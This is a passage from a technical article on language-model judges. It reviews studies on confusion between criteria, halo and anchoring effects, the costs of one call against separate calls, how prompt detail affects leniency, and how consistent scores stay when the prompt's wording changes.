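| Added details that the source lacks | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |

Factual conflicts caused the worst confusion between criteria, lowering the grammar score by 2.78 although the sentences were still grammatical. Spelling mistakes lowered the score for avoiding contradictions by 1.22, though they don't create contradictions. GPT-3.5 did distinguish between some criteria. Added details lowered the score for avoiding unsupported claims by 2.17, but lowered the scores for fluency, coherence and informativeness by less than 0.3.

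Coherence was the weakest criterion. Putting the sentences in the wrong order should lower a coherence score substantially, but it lowered the score by only 0.15, while a false fact lowered it by nearly 20 times as much. A separate coherence prompt is of little use if the judge's answer depends more on accuracy than on order.

GPT-4 noticed the intended damage more reliably than GPT-3.5 but was worse at ignoring damage unrelated to the criterion. A stronger model may find more faults and penalise them all. Prometheus, the predecessor of Prometheus-2, did worst at both.

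Explicitly telling judges to use only the given criterion reduced the problem slightly and inconsistently. Hu and colleagues also had judges list relevant errors before scoring, check their own evaluation against the criterion, or read the definitions of the other criteria. None of these had a consistently large effect. Judges reacted to grammar and contradictions even when the prompt contained no criterion, so the confusion appears to come from how the models grade by default. These models date from 2023, and several false facts in a three-sentence summary are easier to notice than most real errors.

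Predictable wording may also affect the scores on every criterion. Stureborg and colleagues measured the perplexity of the SummEval summaries, which is lower for more predictable text. Summaries that GPT-4 scored 5 had an average perplexity of 5.3 to 6.1, depending on the criterion, compared with 6.3 to 6.4 for those the experts scored 5. If predictable text raises every score, the scores will move together even when each criterion is scored in a separate call.

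### How much splitting the calls changes

In research on human graders, the halo effect is a general impression that spreads across separate scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it in 12 judges that graded essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Halo is the average correlation between competencies in the differences between actual and predicted scores. It is higher when a judge that scores an essay above the prediction for grammar also tends to score it above the prediction for argument.

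When each judge scored all five competencies in one call, halo ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli then had six of the cheaper judges score each competency in its own call. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is the most direct evidence that separate calls make scores more distinct. About half of the halo remained, which fits the results from damaged texts. The experiment was an exploratory addition to a planned study, and it does not show that the separate scores were closer to human graders' scores.

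People may show as much halo as models. On two sets of English essays, the judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first and 0.37 on the second, while trained human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved, because the same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model covered only people. Still, these results give reason to doubt that the gap between judges and people on SummEval (0.979 versus 0.315) is typical.

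Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, doubt that scoring several criteria in one call explains why the scores correlate so strongly. Four judges compared chatbots' responses with a baseline's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict, all in one output. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. When the judges scored one criterion at a time, the raw scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

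This is weaker evidence than Sunkavalli's, because a good chatbot may be better than a poor one on most criteria, and its rank could stay the same even if the scores for single responses became more distinct. Another of their results bears more directly on anchoring, and shows that a model's overall verdict need not follow the scores it has already given. The verdict came after the five criterion scores, yet those scores explained only about 10 per cent of its variation for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

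Each question also has to be asked in a separate conversation. If a team asks about coherence and then about consistency in the same chat, the first score is still part of the input for the second. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an old score on eight judges, using 20 fixed texts, in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a random score below 4 out of 5 from an earlier round. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with these prompts. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B.

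The old score was for a supposed earlier attempt, not for another criterion, so the result applies only indirectly to scoring several criteria at once. The effect also differs from ordinary anchoring. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 5 fell from 0.93 to almost zero whether the old score was 1.0 or 3.9. The drop seems to have depended mostly on the mention of a failed earlier attempt and little on how low its score was.

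Warning the judge about an earlier score did not reliably remove its effect. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 when the prompt told it to disregard the old score, and by 0.63 when it had to analyse each criterion separately. When GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages, however, a warning removed a 7.8-point loss of accuracy. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is simpler and doesn't depend on the task.

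### The case for a single call

*LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) uses a single prompt to avoid the expense of methods such as G-Eval. The prompt contains a conversation, a reply and a required output format, and the judge returns scores for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance together. With Claude v1.3 as the judge, the scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.378 with human ratings on a set of dialogue benchmarks, compared with 0.310 for the best earlier method. The correlation was almost the same on a scale of 0 to 100 (0.376) as on a scale of 0 to 5 with one decimal place (0.378).

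LLM-Eval showed that a single call can produce useful scores for several criteria. Lin and Chen did not compare it with separate calls to the same model, so its lead over earlier methods may be due to the model, Claude, rather than the single call. Putting all the criteria in one prompt shows the judge which faults belong to each, and this might keep it from penalising the same fault twice. The evidence for this benefit is poor, because definitions of the other criteria did not reliably help Hu and colleagues' judges.

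The saving depends on how much the judge writes. Let T be the cost of the text and general instructions, c the cost of one criterion's instructions, o the cost of the output for one criterion, and K the number of criteria. Then

separate calls cost K × (T + c + o), and one call costs T + K × (c + o)

Suppose a judge scores a text on four criteria. The text and general instructions take 1,000 tokens, each criterion takes 100, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. If the judge prints one token per score, separate calls cost 3.1 times as much as a single call. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each criterion, separate calls cost only 1.3 times as much, because the reasoning makes up most of the cost either way.

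*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares the two methods using current models. Three judges graded 1,021 texts from seven benchmarks, with either one criterion per call or all of a text's criteria in a single call. Scoring one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many calls.

| Judge | Cost, separate calls | Cost, one call per text | Change in accuracy with one call | Same, without learner essays |
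|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | +1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | +1.4 points | −0.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | +0.3 points | +1.2 points |

Scoring each criterion in a separate call cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as scoring them together and was no more accurate overall. Only four of the 27 comparisons, which covered three judges and nine sets of texts, showed a clear difference. The single call did better by about 6 points for both Luna and Gemini on essays by learners of English. Both judges graded those essays more harshly than people did and were slightly more lenient in the single call, which probably explains part of the gain. Separate calls did better by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on assistants' replies.

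The single call did change individual verdicts. Luna's two methods gave different verdicts on 24 per cent of the criteria, while repeating the same single-call requests on a sample of texts changed 14 per cent of verdicts. The extra changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Unlike GPT-4 in the anchoring experiment, these judges reason before they answer, so they may decide on every criterion before they print the first score, though no one has tested this explanation. The comparison measured accuracy, not halo, so scores from a single call could still be less distinct from one another.

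A team that adds its criterion scores into one total therefore has little reason to pay for separate calls with a current reasoning model. Separate calls make more sense when each score has its own use, such as showing a student which skill to work on. The order of the prompt then affects the price, because providers charge less for an opening that a request shares with recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion before the text, so nearly all of Luna's calls missed the discount on the text. Putting the text first and the criterion last could avoid much of that cost.

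## Prompt detail, consistency and strictness in reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so they may need less guidance from the prompt than GPT-4 did in 2023. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at three levels of prompt detail. They measured how well each judge agreed with people and whether its mistakes were too generous or too harsh.

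### Three levels of detail

The base prompt is a sentence or two. For sentiment, the judge rates a sentence from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), with 4 as neutral. The short in-context prompt adds fuller instructions and three or four examples. The long one adds a description of each score, a list of principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Because it adds all of these at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the steps.

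For the two rating tasks, the researchers had Grok 4.1 write sentences that varied in sentiment or toxicity. Ten people rated each sentiment sentence and 15 rated each toxicity sentence, all from 1 to 7. The test sets had 501 and 521 sentences. Every judge used four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), and the researchers converted the scores to the 1-to-7 scale before comparing them with the average human rating.

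They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical scores, D_o is usually the average squared difference between two scores for the same text, and D_e is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the whole set. Suppose people rate three sentences 1, 4 and 7, and a judge rates them 2, 4 and 6. Then D_o is 0.67, D_e is 10.4 and alpha is 0.94. If people instead rate the sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives each a 4, the errors are the same size, but D_e is only 0.8 and alpha drops to 0.17. Errors of the same size therefore give a higher alpha when the texts vary widely, and Grok wrote the sentences in this study to vary.

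### Sentiment and toxicity

Prompt detail affected agreement on toxicity but not on sentiment, where alpha was between 0.963 and 0.964 at all three levels of detail. In this table, error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human rating of a sentence, and bias is the distance between the judge's average score and the average human rating over all sentences. Both are in points on the 1-to-7 scale.

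| Prompt | Sentiment error | Toxicity alpha | Toxicity error | Toxicity bias | Toxicity bias without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.39 | 0.910 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Short | 0.37 | 0.916 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Long | 0.36 | 0.941 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute most of the improvement on toxicity to the −3 to 3 scale. A harmless sentence should get −3 on that scale, but zero looks like the natural score for a neutral sentence. After conversion, a zero becomes a 4, which means "moderately toxic" in the human raters' instructions. Judges using this scale overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. The long prompt describes each score, which largely prevents the misunderstanding.

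This explains the bias better than the errors on individual sentences. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the long prompt lowered bias by only 0.03 points, but changing the level of detail still shifted the average error per sentence by 0.10 points, compared with 0.12 when the scale was included. More detail therefore seems to have helped judges place individual sentences on ordinary scales too. Toxicity is also more open to interpretation than sentiment. Agreement among the human raters (alpha) was 0.68 for toxicity and 0.86 for sentiment. In earlier experiments, score descriptions also helped most on criteria that people could interpret in several ways.

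Judges had smaller errors on the two finer scales (0.44 on average) than on the 1-to-7 scale (0.51). GPT-4 also improved with a wider scale in 2024. The human ratings here are fractional averages, which whole numbers from 1 to 7 can't match exactly.

### Equally accurate judges with opposite errors

For the third task, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects. The judge received each question, the correct answer and Gemini's answer, and decided whether Gemini was right. The researchers defined leniency as

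leniency = wrong answers accepted / (wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Leniency | 100% | 0% |
| Score reported for the model | 60% | 40% |

Two research teams that used these judges would report results 20 points apart for the same answers, although the judges are equally accurate.

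The results below cover 12,000 verdicts at each level of detail. The last two columns follow from the error counts and the leniency.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Errors | Leniency | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 406 | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short | 96.8% | 386 | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 475 | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

Switching from the base prompt to the long one barely changed the judges' accuracy but lowered their leniency by 28.9 points. Most of that drop came from new mistakes, because the judges rejected 150 more right answers and accepted only 81 fewer wrong ones.

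The better prompt depends on what the verdicts are for. Judges overstated the share of right answers by 2.1 percentage points with the base prompt, but by only 0.2 points with the long prompt. With the long prompt, the wrong answers they accepted and the right answers they rejected almost cancelled out. The long prompt is therefore better for estimating a model's overall score, even though it produced the most mistakes on individual answers.

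Two judges account for all of the extra errors with the long prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 23 errors with the base prompt and 76 with the long one, and GPT-5.6 Terra went from 31 to 78. The combined total for the other eight judges fell from 352 to 321.

### Why the long prompt made judges stricter

The long prompt also changes what counts as correct. It tells the judge to reject a response that contains "one critical error", even if the final answer looks plausible, and its third step is to check the reasoning behind the answer. A judge that follows these instructions will reject a correct answer if the argument for it is flawed. A long prompt without this rule might not have made judges stricter.

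The researchers' labelling method may also have counted some of this strictness as error. They ran 60 versions of the judge, one for each combination of model, prompt and level of reasoning effort. If at least 90 per cent of the versions agreed on an answer, the majority verdict became the correct label. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, so no judge could be wrong about those. On another 124, a few versions disagreed with the majority, and each dissenting verdict counted as a mistake. In this group, rejections of answers labelled correct rose from 14 with the base prompt to 139 with the long one.

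The researchers settled the remaining 47 answers by hand, and on these the long prompt raised accuracy from 61.8 to 66.3 per cent. There is therefore good evidence that the long prompt made judges stricter, but only weak evidence that it made them less accurate.

### Model choice and reasoning effort

On the correctness task, changing the model had a larger effect than changing the prompt. These are the average differences between two settings:

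| Change | Accuracy | Leniency | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.2 points | 23.2 points | 4.1% |
| Prompt detail | 0.4 points | 18.1 points | 2.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 0.1 points | 2.3 points | 2.0% |

Leniency ranged from 41.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was also the least accurate judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured answers from another Gemini model. The judges didn't grade answers from any other company's model, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient whichever model wrote the answers.

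Lower reasoning effort made almost no difference, with an accuracy of 96.4 per cent compared with 96.5 at the default of medium effort. Because the comparison was only between lower and medium effort, it doesn't show that judges can do without reasoning. The task may also need little reasoning, because a judge that is given the correct answer mostly has to check whether another answer matches it.

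Model choice had a smaller lead over prompt choice on the rating tasks. On sentiment, changing the model shifted bias by 0.08 points and changing the prompt shifted it by 0.05. On toxicity, each shifted bias by 0.15 points, but the prompt had the larger effect on the error per sentence (0.12 against 0.07). No model was consistently the best. GLM-5.3 agreed most with people in four of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale for toxicity, but came ninth out of ten in two others.

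Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) also found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that the best judge depends on the data. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM (a set of paired responses on many subjects), and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of people's votes from Chatbot Arena. Larger models were not always better. Between the 1.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, accuracy rose from 46.3 to 67.8 per cent on LLMBar but fell from 77.9 to 76.9 per cent on PandaLM.

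One remedy is to combine different judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the scores of three models, which reduced bias by 37 per cent on sentiment and 35 per cent on toxicity because some models rate too high and others too low. Asking one model repeatedly helps much less. Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over five answers from the smallest Qwen3 model, but its accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent because the model tended to make the same mistake each time.

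Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend starting with minimal prompt detail and low reasoning effort. Their results for sentiment support this, but for toxicity the long prompt cut the average error by about a quarter, which could easily justify the extra text.

### Stability when the wording changes

A judge should also give nearly the same scores when the prompt contains a typo. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven somewhat older judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms.

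Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, the texts take the place of students and the four wordings take the place of questions. The probability that a text of hidden quality θ gets a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

The threshold b_k is the quality at which a text has a 50 per cent chance of scoring at least k, and a is how sharply the prompt's wording separates good texts from bad ones. Each wording has its own a and thresholds, but a text's quality is the same across wordings. If a is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, a text with a quality of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of scoring at least 4. If typing errors in the prompt raise the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50 per cent.

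Choi and colleagues derive two measures of reliability from this model:

- **Prompt consistency.** For each wording, they group the texts by score, calculate how much hidden quality varies within each group, and average over the groups. C_V is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean. Lower is better, and they accept values up to 0.10.
- **Marginal reliability.** This is V / (V + U), where V is the variance of the estimated qualities and U is the average uncertainty of each estimate. They accept values of at least 0.7. A judge that gives nearly every text the same score will have a low value, because its scores contain little information about which texts are better.

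On SummEval, C_V was below 0.20 in 20 of 28 combinations of judge and criterion. No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for relevance, consistency and fluency but had a C_V of 0.29 for coherence.

C_V can also fail to detect changes in strictness of the kind that the long prompt caused in the correctness task. If one wording made a judge score every text exactly one point lower, the same texts would still be grouped together and C_V would be zero.

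### Detailed definitions and written reasoning

Choi and colleagues then lengthened the definitions in the Topical-Chat prompt but kept its three short steps. The original prompt defines naturalness as whether a person would naturally say the reply. The longer definition adds fluency, phrasing and tone, with an instruction to lower the score for stiff or repetitive wording.

Averaged over five criteria, C_V fell from 0.21 to 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.23 to 0.19 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.15 to 0.12 for Qwen3-30B. The starting values for the other four judges are uncertain because two tables in the paper swap GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini and one Llama 4 model with the other. Marginal reliability hardly changed.

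The researchers also asked for written reasoning before the scores, and report that this made judges more stable still. The averages over the five criteria are less favourable:

| Judge | C_V, detailed definitions | C_V, detailed definitions and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.28 | 0.24 |
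| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Four judges became more stable and three became less stable, and the overall average rose slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17. Two of the three that became less stable, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B, are smaller versions of judges that became more stable. A weaker judge may write a different analysis whenever the prompt changes slightly, which would also change its scores.

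The prompts' instructions use a scale from 1 to 5 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but their answer format uses 1 to 3. The printed version with written reasoning uses 1 to 5 in both places, so some of the difference in results may come from removing this contradiction.

### Stable judges can still disagree with people

On SummEval's fluency ratings, GPT-4o had a C_V of 0.06 and a marginal reliability of 0.90, both well within the limits, but its alpha with the human ratings was −0.05. Its Pearson correlation with them was 0.56, so it ranked the summaries in a roughly similar order but used the scale very differently.

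A judge can also fail a reliability test and still agree well with people. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a marginal reliability of only 0.55 on SummEval's consistency criterion, too low to pass. But its scores had a correlation of 0.75 and an alpha of 0.67 with the human ratings, the best match of any judge on any SummEval criterion. Choi and colleagues advise comparing a judge with people only after it has passed both reliability tests. A team that followed this advice would have rejected Gemini without learning how well it agreed with the human ratings.

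The experiment with longer definitions did not measure agreement with human raters. In Murugadoss and colleagues' tests on Topical-Chat, judges given a full rubric agreed with human raters no better than judges given only the criterion's name. Longer definitions may therefore make scores more consistent on this dataset without making them more accurate.

### How often researchers check their judges

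Only a comparison with human ratings can show whether a judge is accurate as well as stable. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveys 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 679 used a language-model judge, and 254 of those 679 (37.4 per cent) explicitly compared it with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite this survey when they write that fewer than 8 per cent of studies with a language-model judge make the comparison, but that figure is the share of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge.

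Even at the correct rate, nearly two-thirds of the papers with a judge reported no such comparison. Many could have made one with little extra work. Another 179 papers used both a judge and human raters without comparing them, and in about three-quarters of these papers, the judge and the raters had scored at least one of the same criteria.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues also collected the published correlations from 70 papers they had checked by hand. Judges agreed with people moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlation was around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. The figures come from different judges, texts and raters, so they don't show that a holistic prompt works better. But a good result for overall quality is no evidence that the same judge can score coherence, so a team that relies on separate criteria needs human ratings for each one.
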